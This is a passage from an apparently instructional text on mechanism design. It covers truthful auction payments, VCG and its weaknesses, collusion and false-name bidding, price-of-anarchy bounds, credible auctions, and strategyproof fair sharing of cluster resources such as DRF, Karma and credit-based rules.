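No price can make truth the best report under a rule that isn't monotone. Suppose an airport reserves one slot for the airline with the lowest reported value, to help small carriers, and an airline wins it by reporting 3 but loses it by reporting 4. The price can't depend on the winner's own report, or the winner would report whichever value brought the lowest price. An airline that values the slot at 3 would therefore have to want it at the same price that deters an airline that values it at 4, which is impossible. Monotonicity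 also requires that asking for more never improves a user's chances, and the cluster scheduler that favours users who claim to need two processors per task violates this.

For a complicated allocator, the operator can find the critical payments by testing different bids. *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) does this for a building where many companies keep their servers and bid for payments to cut their power use in an emergency. For each winner, the program repeatedly changes the bid and reruns the whole allocation to see whether the company still wins, halving the range of possible prices each time. Ten reruns narrow a range of 1,000 to about 1, so an allocation with 50 winners needs about 500 reruns. The search also works for a neural network, as long as the network is monotone. The FCC's falling clock for television stations found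 the sellers' critical payments without this kind of search.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

Most bidders have more than one want. An airline might take a slot at 8:00, or one at 8:30 for less, or both for a good deal more. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule handles bidders like this. Each bidder reports a value for every bundle it might receive, and the allocator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Bidder *n* then pays

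*p* = *A* − *B*

*A* is the highest total value the other bidders could have had without *n*, and *B* is the total value they get in the chosen allocation. Bidder *n* pays *A* − *B*, the loss that *n* causes the others.

The payment formula implies that truth is the best report. Bidder *n*'s utility is its own value minus its payment, which equals its own value plus *B* minus *A*. It can't influence *A*, which depends only on the others' reports. Its own value plus *B* is the total value of the allocation, which the allocator maximises if *n* reports truthfully. A false report therefore can't lead to a better allocation for *n*.

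Suppose an allocator has two identical units. Bidder 1 wants both and values the pair at 10, bidder 2 wants one unit for 6, and bidder 3 wants one for 1. The best allocation gives both units to bidder 1, who pays 7, the total value bidders 2 and 3 would have received if bidder 1 had not taken part.

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives a version of Holmström's theorem that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only rule that makes truth the best report, always maximises welfare, and neither charges nor pays the losers. A designer who dislikes VCG's prices therefore has to give up at least one of those properties.

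Sellers have good reasons to dislike Vickrey auctions. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for one, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 win, and each pays the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. That is zero, since the others get $2 billion of value with or without it. If bidder 3 had stayed away, the government would have collected $2 billion, so adding a competitor reduces its revenue to nothing.

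The prices can also look arbitrary. If one bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for two, and another offers 12 for one and 20 for two, each gets one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1.

Budget limits do more damage, because truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. Suppose carrier A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion but can't bid more than $1.2 billion. Carrier B will bid $0.8 billion for one licence. Carrier C will bid either $1.1 billion for one or nothing, depending on a deal that A can't see. If C bids nothing, A could get both licences for $0.8 billion, but only if it bids less than $0.4 billion for a single one. If C bids $1.1 billion, A must bid more than $0.8 billion for a single licence to beat B. No report by A is best in both cases, even though A could afford the price in either one.

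### When the optimisation program takes shortcuts

The VCG proof assumes that the allocator finds the best allocation, which can be very hard with many items and overlapping requests. Lehmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even if every bidder is single-minded, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Allocators that have to decide fast therefore use heuristics, which usually find a good allocation but can miss the best one.

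A common heuristic ranks requests by value per unit and serves each one that still fits. With the same three bidders, it serves bidder 2 first. Bidder 1's request for two units then no longer fits, so the other unit goes to bidder 3.

| Bidder | Request | Value per unit | Result | VCG formula charges | Critical payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both units for 10 | 5 | refused | 0 | – |
| 2 | one unit for 6 | 6 | served | 9 | 5 |
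| 3 | one unit for 1 | 1 | served | 0 | 0 |

The heuristic lowers welfare from 10 to 7, and it also makes the VCG formula charge bidder 2 more than its unit is worth. Without bidder 2, the heuristic would have given both units to bidder 1, for a value of 10. With bidder 2, the other bidders' total value is only 1, from bidder 3. Bidder 2 therefore pays the difference of 9 and loses 3 by reporting truthfully. It would do better to report 4 and win nothing.

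Bidder 1 has the opposite incentive. If it reports 13 instead of 10, its value per unit rises to 6.5 and it wins both units. The formula charges it 7, the value the others lose, and it makes a profit of 3.

Critical payments remove both incentives. Bidder 2 pays 5, the bid below which it would rank behind bidder 1, for a profit of 1. Bidder 1 would have to pay 12 for the pair, so it would lose 2 by exaggerating. The ranking is monotone, so the general result applies even if the allocation isn't the best one. An operator that replaces an exact program with a heuristic therefore has to change the payments too.

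The choice of ranking affects how much welfare the heuristic can lose. Suppose one bidder offers 2 for a single item and another offers 100 for all 100 items on sale. Ranking by value per item accepts the bid of 2 and refuses the bid of 100. Lehmann and colleagues instead divide the value by the square root of the number of items, which gives the larger bid a score of 10 and the smaller one a score of 2. They prove that with *k* items this ranking always achieves at least 1/√*k* of the best possible welfare, or a tenth for 100 items. A fast method can't guarantee a substantially larger share unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised solution, which nobody has shown. A guarantee of a tenth is weak, but the ranking did far better on average in the experiments they cite.

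Critical payments don't extend to bidders with several wants. Lehmann and colleagues prove that no payments of any kind make the value-per-unit heuristic strategyproof for such bidders. Their example translates to two slots, at 8:00 and 8:05:

1. Airline R bids 10 for the 8:00 slot. Airline G would take the 8:05 slot alone, for less than 10, or both slots for more.
2. If G reports more than 20 for the pair, the heuristic gives it both slots. Otherwise R gets 8:00 and G gets 8:05. G's price for each outcome can't depend on its own report, so the pair costs a fixed amount more than the single slot.
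3. Suppose the pair is worth just over 20 to G and the single slot just under 10. Honesty gets G the pair, so the extra charge can't exceed about 10, or G would understate the pair's value.
4. Now suppose the pair is worth just under 20 and the single slot nothing. Honesty gets G only the single slot, so the extra charge has to be at least about 20, or G would overstate the pair's value.

No charge satisfies both requirements. The heuristic uses the average value of G's two slots, when it should compare the extra value of the 8:00 slot to G with its value to R. Lehmann and colleagues cite a report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, since each usually wanted all the sites in one area. An airline at its hub or a carrier building a national network is clearly not single-minded.

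### Losers who collude and bidders with two names

Strategyproof rules protect against manipulation by one bidder using one identity. Suppose again that bidder 1 wants both units and values the pair at 10, but bidders 2 and 3 now want one unit each and value it at 3. With truthful reports under VCG, bidder 1 gets both units and pays 6. Bidders 2 and 3 can change this outcome by both exaggerating their values.

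| Bidders 2 and 3 report | Winner | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays | Joint profit of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (true) | bidder 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 10 and 3 | bidders 2 and 3 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 and 10 | bidders 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When bidders 2 and 3 both claim 10, each gets a unit for free, and welfare falls from 10 to 6. Neither appears to cause a loss. Without bidder 2, for example, the others could get at most 10 from the units, and bidder 3's claim already provides that much. Charging critical payments with the value-per-unit heuristic has the same flaw, and there claims of 6 each are enough to get both units free.

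The deal requires trust, because if bidder 3 reports its true value after all, it still gets its unit free and bidder 2 pays 7 for something worth 3. A single party that wants both units and values them at 6 can avoid this problem by entering under two names. If it bids 10 under each, it takes both units for nothing, although it would have lost with an honest bid. It still risks misjudging its rival. If bidder 1 valued the pair at 16, the party would win but pay 6 under each name, 12 in total for units worth 6.

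Losing bidders can't do this in a second-price auction of one item. Graham and Marshall (1987) showed that a group of colluding bidders gains nothing in such an auction unless it contains the two bidders with the highest values, because otherwise an outsider still sets the price or wins. Ausubel and Milgrom explain that it becomes possible with package bids because bidder 1 values the units only together. If bidder 1 instead valued each unit separately at 5, bidders 2 and 3 would have to pay 5 each to win the units, whatever values they reported, and would lose 2 each.

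Their general result is that neither collusion among losers nor bidding under several names is profitable under VCG when goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. If even one bidder's values can break this condition, and the others can have any values that add up across items, there are cases in which both strategies are profitable. Slots at the two ends of a route and spectrum licences in neighbouring regions are often worth more together than separately, and selling packages is most useful for such goods.

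Winners can gain by colluding even when the goods are substitutes. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods and two bidders. One bidder values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. With honest reports, each gets its preferred good, pays 8 and gains 2. If each reports no interest in the other's preferred good, each pays nothing and gains 10. *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to a seller's revenue.

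Yokoo and colleagues also prove that a designer can't fix the false-name problem without giving up some welfare. A rule is false-name-proof if truthful bidding under one name is always a bidder's best strategy. They show that no auction of packages can be false-name-proof and also always choose the allocation with the highest welfare. The proof uses three situations, here with numbers filled in:

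1. Bidder X wants good 1 for 10, bidder Z wants good 2 for 10, and bidder Y wants the pair for 12. Welfare is highest if X and Z win. X would still win with any report above 2, since its report and Z's 10 would beat 12. If truth is its best report, X therefore can't pay more than 2, and neither can Z.
2. A single bidder now values each good at 10 and the pair at 20, and faces only Y. It should win both. It can't pay more than 4, or it would pose as X and Z and pay 2 under each name.
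3. Another bidder values each good at 5 and the pair at 10, and faces only Y. Y should win, because 12 is more than 10. But if this bidder reports 10 for each good and 20 for the pair, it gets both for at most 4 and gains at least 6.

The auction can't be false-name-proof, because a bidder can use false names to get a lower price in the second situation and can gain by exaggerating in the third. The argument holds for any payment rule, not just VCG.

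Selling everything as one package to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid, removes any advantage from bidding under extra names, since they can only raise the price. But it can lose welfare. Two small bidders who value separate units at 8 each, 16 in total, lose to one who values both at 10. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes another false-name-proof protocol that achieved higher welfare in simulations, though it doesn't always maximise welfare.

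A mechanism that resists manipulation by groups can still be vulnerable to false names. Suppose an allocator sets a fixed price and draws lots among everyone willing to pay it. No group can lie in a way that makes some members better off and none worse off, but a bidder can improve its odds by entering more names. An allocator that can check identities has an easier task than the theorem suggests. Inventing an airline is hard because airlines need operating licences. But a cluster account may need only a new email address, and the television auction showed that bidders can hide common ownership behind different company names even when the seller is a government.

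### Welfare when reports aren't true

Many allocators charge winners what they bid, which gives everyone a reason to bid below their true value. Theorists measure how bad the resulting equilibrium can be with the price of anarchy, which compares welfare in the worst equilibrium with the best possible welfare. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defends using a ratio because a designer may not know the scale of the market. A guarantee of losing no more than €1 million is useless where the capacity is worth €10,000, while a guarantee of achieving a given share of the best possible welfare is meaningful at any scale.

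At equilibrium, a first-price auction of one item achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare. Suppose the highest value is 10. The bidder with that value could bid 5, which would either win and earn a profit of 5 or lose because someone else is already bidding at least 5. At equilibrium, the bidder does at least as well as it would by bidding 5, so its profit and the price together come to at least 5. Welfare is everyone's profits plus the price, so it is at least 5.

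Drawing the trial bid at random from a suitable range raises the bound to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016), a survey, shows that the same kind of inequality covers many other auctions. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved the 63% bound for many items sold at once in separate first-price auctions, as *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) recounts. Their result covers a class of values in which items don't complement each other, so it doesn't apply to an airline that needs matching slots. Bounds proved in this way also hold when bidders randomise or coordinate through a shared signal.

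Heuristic allocators also have a welfare guarantee when bidders act strategically. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009) studies allocators that rank requests and serve them in order, as Mirage did. If such a heuristic achieves at least 1/*c* of the best welfare with honest reports, it still achieves at least 1/(*c* + 0.58) at equilibrium when winners pay their bids. A guarantee of a tenth of the best welfare, for example, falls only to about 9.5%. The result applies to bidders with several wants, for whom no payments make the value-per-unit heuristic strategyproof.

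The bound doesn't carry over to exact allocators that sell packages. Suppose two bidders each value a package of 100 items at 1 and bid 1 for it, while 100 small bidders each value a single item at 1 and bid nothing. An exact allocator accepts one of the package bids. A small bidder acting alone would have to bid at least 1 to displace it, so no bidder gains by changing its bid, and welfare is 1 instead of 100. Under the square-root ranking, a small bidder could beat both package bids by offering just over 0.1, so the same bids wouldn't be an equilibrium.

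A rule under which truth isn't the best report can sometimes give a better guarantee than any truthful rule. Suppose one airline might sell a slot to another, and the designer knows nothing about how the two are likely to value it. Hartline describes a rule that tosses a coin to decide which side names a take-it-or-leave-it price. If chosen, the seller will ask for more than its true value, and the buyer will offer less. The rule still achieves at least half of the gains that the best rule designed for those particular traders would, and at least 37% of all possible gains. No rule that relies on both sides reporting their values honestly can guarantee any fixed share of those gains.

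These bounds describe the worst equilibrium, and typical results may be much better. They don't cover bidders who collude or who haven't yet worked out their best bids.

### Large markets

A bidder gains less from lying when it has little effect on the price. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same amount per unit, here the highest losing bid. Suppose two units are on sale, bidder A wants both and values each at 10, and bidder B wants one and values it at 8. If both bid honestly, A wins both units at 8 each and gains 4. If A asks for only one unit, both bidders win, so there is no losing bid, the price is zero, and A gains 10. This is called demand reduction, the buyer's version of supply reduction.

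Now suppose 1,000 units are on sale and rivals' bids near the price of 8 are a cent apart. If A gives up one unit, it lowers the price of the other by a cent but loses a profit of 2, so it does better to bid truthfully. Economists call such a rule strategyproof in the large, meaning that in a big market, truth is nearly the best report for a bidder that is uncertain about what the others will report.

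That uncertainty is essential. If A knew that the next bid below its own were 0 instead of 7.99, it could cut the price to zero by giving up a unit, however many bidders took part. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that uniform-price auctions therefore fail a stricter test, which requires truth to be nearly best against any possible set of rival reports. The paper also criticises both standards for checking bidders one at a time and assuming that each is content with a nearly best strategy. If each of 10,000 bidders can gain a cent by lying, many may do so, and the combined effect could be large. The paper proposes a stronger standard, which requires that in a large market, with high probability, truth is exactly the best report for all bidders at once.

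A large market can also limit the damage from untruthful bids. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) finds that the share of welfare lost in uniform-price auctions shrinks towards zero as the market grows, if each bidder has some chance of not turning up. Without that chance, bidders can reach equilibria where the price stays low because they all know who will turn up.

Each bidder's size relative to the market is what matters, and the number of bidders is a poor guide to it. *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*, by Baisa and Burkett, models one big buyer among countless tiny ones. In a uniform-price auction the tiny buyers bid their true values, but any serious bid by the big one sets the price, so it has the same reason as A to ask for less. A hub airline is in the same position, however many other carriers fly there. The American television auction had hundreds of owners, but OTA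 still held 11 stations in Pittsburgh alone.

### Auctioneers who cheat

All the proofs so far assume that the allocator follows its own rule, but the auctioneer in a sealed second-price auction can invent a second-highest bid. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by deviating from the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

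"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties: static (each bidder submits one sealed bid), strategyproof, and credible.

| Auction | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays its own bid | yes | no | yes |
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | yes | yes | no |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | no | yes | yes |

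An auctioneer in a first-price auction can't make up the price, because each winner pays its own bid and knows what it was. In the rising auction, the auctioneer could fake a rival's bids to push up the price, but the last real bidder might then drop out and leave the item unsold. If the auctioneer has set the best opening price, that risk outweighs the possible gain. The theorem assumes that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, that only winners pay, and that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately.

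If the auctioneer publishes every bid when the auction closes, as the FCC does, false second-highest bids are easy to spot. A public slot coordinator also has less to gain from high prices than a company that rents out processors, though it could still favour a particular airline. However, publishing bids lets rivals study each other's values and use the record to punish or signal to one another.

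Cryptography offers another solution. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) describes an auction in which bidders first send locked bids that nobody can read or change, then unlock them in a second round. The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but must set their bids before seeing the real ones. The choice of locking scheme matters because some schemes could let an auctioneer turn the bidders' locked bids into a new locked bid, just below the highest, without reading them.

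## Proofs for allocation without payments: fair shares and credits

Many allocators can't charge for capacity. A university's departments share a cluster that the university has already bought, and a charity can't ask hospitals to bid for masks. Without payments, exaggerating a report has no disadvantage for a user unless the rule creates one. Some rules give users less of what they really use if they misstate one of their needs, and others give users less tomorrow if they take more today.

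### What no rule can do

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on such rules. Suppose a rule picks one of three or more outcomes without using chance, could pick any of them given the right reports, and lets participants rank them in any order. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins.

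For example, five airlines vote on whether a runway should close for repairs on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday night. The night with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier night. Two airlines want Monday, two want Tuesday, and the fifth wants Wednesday but prefers Tuesday to Monday. If everyone votes honestly, Monday wins the tie. The fifth airline gains by voting for Tuesday instead, because Tuesday then wins. Under any other voting rule, some other set of preferences would also give an airline a reason to misreport.

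The theorem may not apply to sharing a resource, because users don't rank the outcomes in every possible order. Each usually cares only about its own share and wants more until its need is met. Max-min fairness uses this by raising everyone's allocation together and stopping each user's at the amount it requested. If three users request 2, 5 and 9 of 12 processors, they get 2, 5 and 5. The third user would still get 5 if it asked for 900. The second can't gain by asking for more than 5, because it already has all it needs, and asking for less would reduce its share.

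### Dominant Resource Fairness

Computing jobs need several resources at once, so an allocator has to decide what an equal share means when one user mostly needs memory and another mostly needs processors. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) after seeing users trick schedulers. A user's dominant resource is the one for which they need the largest fraction of the total supply. DRF gives every user the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

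In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2, A has two thirds of the memory (12 GB) and B has two thirds of the processors (6). The tasks use all 9 processors, so neither user can run more.

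The table shows what happens if A misreports. (Fractions of a task stand for a task that runs part of the time.)

| What A reports | Useful tasks for A | Tasks for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 processor, 3 GB | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| the truth, but from two accounts | 4.15 | 1.38 |

When A claims to need 6 GB per task, each of its tasks appears to use a third of the memory. DRF therefore gives each user enough for 2.25 tasks, so A receives 13.5 GB but can use only 9 GB.

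In the general proof, a user who gains by misreporting must receive more of every resource it needs, including its dominant one. DRF never gives anyone more than the common share of any resource, so the common share would have to rise, and everyone else would also receive more of everything. That is impossible because at least one resource had already run out under honest reports.

The same proof covers groups of users who lie together, but not false-name bidding. In the last row of the table, A has two accounts and collects two shares. DRF therefore needs an operator that knows which accounts belong to the same person.

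Sharing by prices is easier to manipulate. Bodwin, Friedman and Shenker, in *Manipulability of the Price Mechanism for Data Centers*, study a market in which each user has the same budget and prices adjust until demand fits supply. In their example, user 1 needs only processors, while users 2 and 3 need 1.5% of the memory for every 1% of the processors. With honest reports, each user gets a third of the processors. If user 1 pretends to need some memory too, memory becomes the scarce resource and the price of processors falls to zero. User 1 then buys a third of the memory, leaves it unused, and gets 5/9 of the processors. With *n* users, nobody can gain by more than a factor of 2 − 1/*n*, which is 5/3 for three users. In randomly generated markets, the gains were usually below 7% for two users and below 0.5% for ten.

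### What strategyproofness costs

DRF can leave a lot of capacity idle. Suppose 99 users need processors and hardly any memory, while one user needs memory and a tiny amount of processor time. Each gets about 1% of its dominant resource, and then the processors run out. The last user can't use any more memory without more processor time, so 98% of the memory stays free. An allocator could take a little processor time from the others and give the last user nearly all the memory, which would almost double the total use.

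Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, ask how much of this loss is unavoidable. They measure a user's utility by the share of its dominant resource that it can use, and welfare by the sum of these shares. Their benchmark is the fair allocation with the highest welfare, where fair means that every user does at least as well as under an equal split of all resources and no user prefers another's bundle.

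An allocator that computes this best fair allocation isn't strategyproof. In their example, the total supply of each resource counts as one unit. User 1 needs 0.5 units of memory for each unit of processors, and user 2 needs 0.6 units of processors for each unit of memory. The best fair allocation gives user 1 a utility of 0.571 and user 2 a utility of 0.714. If user 1 claims to need 0.6 units of memory instead of 0.5, the two users' reported needs become symmetric and the allocator gives each a utility of 0.625. User 1 gains from the false claim, but total welfare falls from 1.286 to 1.25.

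Any strategyproof rule must give up some welfare to prevent such lies. Suppose each of two users needs half a unit of the other's dominant resource for each unit of its own. A rule that wastes nothing must give at least one of them a utility of 2/3 or more. Say this is user 2, whose dominant resource is memory. Now suppose user 2 really needs almost no processors. It could still report the old need, so a strategyproof rule must let it keep at least two thirds of the memory. User 1 then gets at most a third of the memory, which lets it use two thirds of the processors, so welfare is at most 4/3. A fair allocation could split the memory equally and let user 1 use almost all the processors, for a welfare of nearly 3/2. The strategyproof rule therefore loses about a ninth of the welfare that a fair allocation could achieve.

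With two resources, this loss shrinks as users are added. Lou and Luo prove that, with *n* users, the best fair welfare is at least 1 + 1/(9*n* + 6) times what a strategyproof, fair and waste-free rule can guarantee. They also construct a rule, Corrected Resource Balancing, that keeps this ratio to at most 1 + 1/*n*. For 100 users, the unavoidable loss is therefore between about 0.1% and 1%. The rule starts from the best fair allocation and adjusts the balance between the two resources to remove the influence of one user's report on it. In the first example, it gives both users 5/8 whether or not user 1 lies. On samples drawn from Google's records of processor and memory requests, the best fair welfare was on average about 1.1% higher than the rule's with 10 users and 0.24% higher with 100.

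With three or more resources, the result reverses. Lou and Luo prove that with *m* resources, no strategyproof rule that gives every user at least the value of an equal split can guarantee more than 1/*m* of the best fair welfare. An equal split and DRF both achieve that guarantee, and drawing lots doesn't improve it. A modern cluster shares at least processors, memory and graphics processors, so its operator can't improve the worst-case guarantee by replacing DRF with another such rule. Some other rule may still do better on the jobs that a real cluster receives, because the theorem concerns only the worst possible set of needs.

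### When needs change over time

DRF and max-min fairness are based only on current needs, but many users' needs vary a lot over time. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined records from Google and the database company Snowflake and found that for 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

Max-min fairness remains strategyproof when applied separately in each round, but it can treat users very unequally over time. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three users who each contribute one machine to a pool. Users 1 and 2 want two machines in each of three rounds. User 3 wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. Users 1 and 2 get 1.5 machines each in the first two rounds, and everyone gets one in the third. Each user wanted six machine-rounds in total, but users 1 and 2 got four each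 and user 3 got one.

Strategyproofness also depends on surplus capacity being worthless to the user who holds it. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, point out that a user with no urgent work may still have some small use for a machine, such as running spare copies of tasks in case one fails. If that user truthfully reports no urgent need, it gets nothing, so it does better to claim an urgent need. Freeman and colleagues prove that if surplus capacity has any value, no rule can both be strategyproof and always give capacity to those who need it most.

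Equalising what users have received so far would address the unequal totals, but a user can then gain by asking for less. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) repeats an example with 8 units per round. User 1 always wants all 8. User 2 wants 8 in rounds 1 and 3, and user 3 wants 8 in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | User 1's total |
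|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 honest | user 1: 4, user 2: 4 | user 1: 2, user 3: 6 | user 1: 3, user 2: 5 | 9 |
| User 1 claims 0 in round 1 | user 2: 8 | user 1: 4, user 3: 4 | user 1: 6, user 2: 2 | 10 |

User 1 gives up its 4 units in round 1, so it enters round 2 with nothing and gets a larger share against user 3. In round 3 it recovers most of what it gave up, because user 2 is now far ahead in total units. As a result, user 3 drops from 6 units to 4.

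Fikioris and colleagues prove that no user can raise its total by more than half in this way (a factor of 3/2), and they construct cases where the gain approaches a factor of √2, or about 41%. To prove the upper bound, they show that units the liar gives up go to other users, so the combined gain of everyone who comes out ahead can't exceed the liar's honest total. The liar can only gain units from someone who is at least as far ahead as it is, so it gets at most half of that combined gain. Fikioris and colleagues also prove that asking for too much never helps, because surplus units count against a user in later rounds. If users need several resources, the limit is higher and depends on how much the importance of each resource differs between the liar and the others.

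To profit, the liar has to know what others will want. If user 3 returns in round 3 instead of user 2, user 1 gets 10 units in total by being honest and 8 by telling the same lie. Vuppalapati and colleagues show that among *n* users, a liar who guesses wrong can end up with only 2/(*n* + 2) of its honest total, or a third with four users. Most users of a busy cluster couldn't make such predictions, but two teams whose work follows a published timetable might, as might a program that has analyzed months of logs.

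Equalising totals can also leave a user worse off than if it had never joined. In an example by Freeman and colleagues, three users contribute three units each. In each of the first nine rounds, they want 1, 2 and 6 units and get them. In round ten, users 1 and 2 both want nine units, and all nine go to user 1, who has received the least so far. With only its own three units, user 2 would have had the same amount in the first nine rounds and three units instead of none in the tenth.

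### Flexible lending

Freeman and colleagues designed a rule, flexible lending, that restores strategyproofness by fixing each user's total allocation in advance. A user that contributes one machine for 100 rounds starts with 100 tokens and spends one for each machine-round it receives. When users with tokens want more than the pool holds, the rule divides the pool among them in proportion to their contributions, up to what each wants. When they want less, it hands out the leftover units anyway and deducts tokens for those too.

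Under this rule every user receives the same number of units over the whole period, whatever it reports, so a false report can only shift units from one round to another. If a user asks for less than it needs, it gives up units it urgently wants for later ones that may be worth less. If it asks for more, it uses tokens on surplus units instead of saving those tokens for later. The argument also works when surplus capacity has some value.

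Freeman and colleagues show how the rule can waste capacity, using an example with three users, four rounds and one machine per user. User 1 takes all three machines in the first round and one in the second, which uses up its four tokens. In the third round it wants a machine and one is free, but the rule assigns that machine to users who have tokens and don't need it.

A user can also run out of tokens through no fault of its own. Suppose it needs one unit in the first round and one in the last. Another user spends all its tokens at the start, and nobody wants the units in the rounds between. The rule divides those units among the users who still have tokens and charges them. By the last round the first user has almost no tokens left, so it gets one useful unit instead of two. Freeman and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, since a user always gets at least half the utility of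 keeping its own share. In their simulations, every user got at least 98% of that utility.

A stricter rule, for users who want full protection, alternates two rounds of borrowing with two rounds of repayment. It is strategyproof and leaves no user worse off than with their own share, but it wastes more capacity because repayment ignores current needs. With three rounds of borrowing, the rule is no longer strategyproof.

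### Karma

Karma, the system built by Vuppalapati and colleagues, uses credits instead of a fixed total. (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues tested a different scheme of the same name on people.) In every round, the operator guarantees each user part of its fair share, puts the rest in a common pool, and gives each user free credits to borrow from it. A user that needs less than its guaranteed part donates the difference and earns one credit for each donated unit that somebody borrows. A user spends one credit for each unit it borrows from the pool. When there isn't enough for all the borrowers, those with the most credits go first.

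In the paper's example, three users share six units. Each user's fair share is two units, one of which is guaranteed. Each user starts with six credits and gets one free credit per round. User C needs little at first and a lot in rounds 4 and 5.

| Round | Units for A, B, C | Credits afterwards for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
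| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

Each user ends with eight units. Under max-min fairness in each round, A would have had ten and C five.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that Karma never leaves a unit idle while somebody wants it, and that a user who lies can gain by a factor of at most 3/2, the same limit as under a rule that equalises totals. For a group of users acting together, the limit is 2. All these results assume that the guaranteed part is zero, in which case Karma allocates units exactly as the rule that equalises totals does. They leave open the more useful case, in which users can count on something every round. In tests on real workloads with users who reported their true needs, Karma matched the average performance of max-min fairness and cut the gap between users by a factor of up to 2.4.

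### Credit fairness

Zahedi and Freeman argue that Karma doesn't do enough for users who lend. Their standard, credit fairness, treats a credit as a claim on a unit. A user who lends a unit gains a credit, and a user who borrows one can lose a credit. Each user is entitled to their own contribution plus their credits, or minus their debt. No user may get more than their entitlement while another user wants more and has less than their own entitlement.

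LendRecoup first serves users up to their entitlements, then gives the rest to those who have received the least relative to their contributions. In the example, user 3 lent its machine for two rounds and got only one unit in the third. LendRecoup instead gives it all three machines in the third round, and every user ends with three units. Any rule that is credit fair and never wastes capacity also leaves each user at least as well off as with its own share.

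The price is strategyproofness. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit fair, waste-free and strategyproof if it treats users the same regardless of their names. Their proof uses three users with one unit each. In round 1, user 1 can use one unit but claims to need none:

| User 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
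| gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| gets if it lies in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

User 1 gives up a unit, which goes to user 2 and puts user 2 in debt. User 1 earns a credit that brings it an extra half unit in round 2, and user 2 still owes a unit in round 5, when the two compete. Any rule that meets the other conditions must allocate the units this way, so no other rule that meets them can remove the gain. LendRecoup protects against lies aimed at the current round, but a user who looks several rounds ahead can still profit, and nobody has proved a limit on how much.

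The table compares the rules for the case where surplus capacity is worthless to its holder.

| Rule | Always serves someone who needs the capacity | Truth is always best | Compared with keeping one's own share | Lenders can reclaim what they lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | no | yes | equal | nothing is lent |
| Max-min in each round | yes | yes | never worse | no |
| Equalised totals | yes | no | can be worse | not always |
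| Flexible lending | no | yes | at least half as good | totals are fixed |
| Karma, part of the share guaranteed | yes | no | can be worse | not always |
| LendRecoup | yes | no | never worse | yes |

Zahedi and Freeman also ran four of these rules on Google's records, with 50 users over 500 rounds. About 36% of users did worse under Karma and equalised totals than they would have with their own machines, though the worst-off lost only about 4% on average. Nobody lost under LendRecoup or max-min fairness in each round. Equalised totals and Karma did best at narrowing the gap between the best-off and worst-off users relative to their contributions. The simulated users always told the truth, so the results can't show whether LendRecoup would keep its advantage if some users lied.

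### Scarcity and the price of ignoring lies

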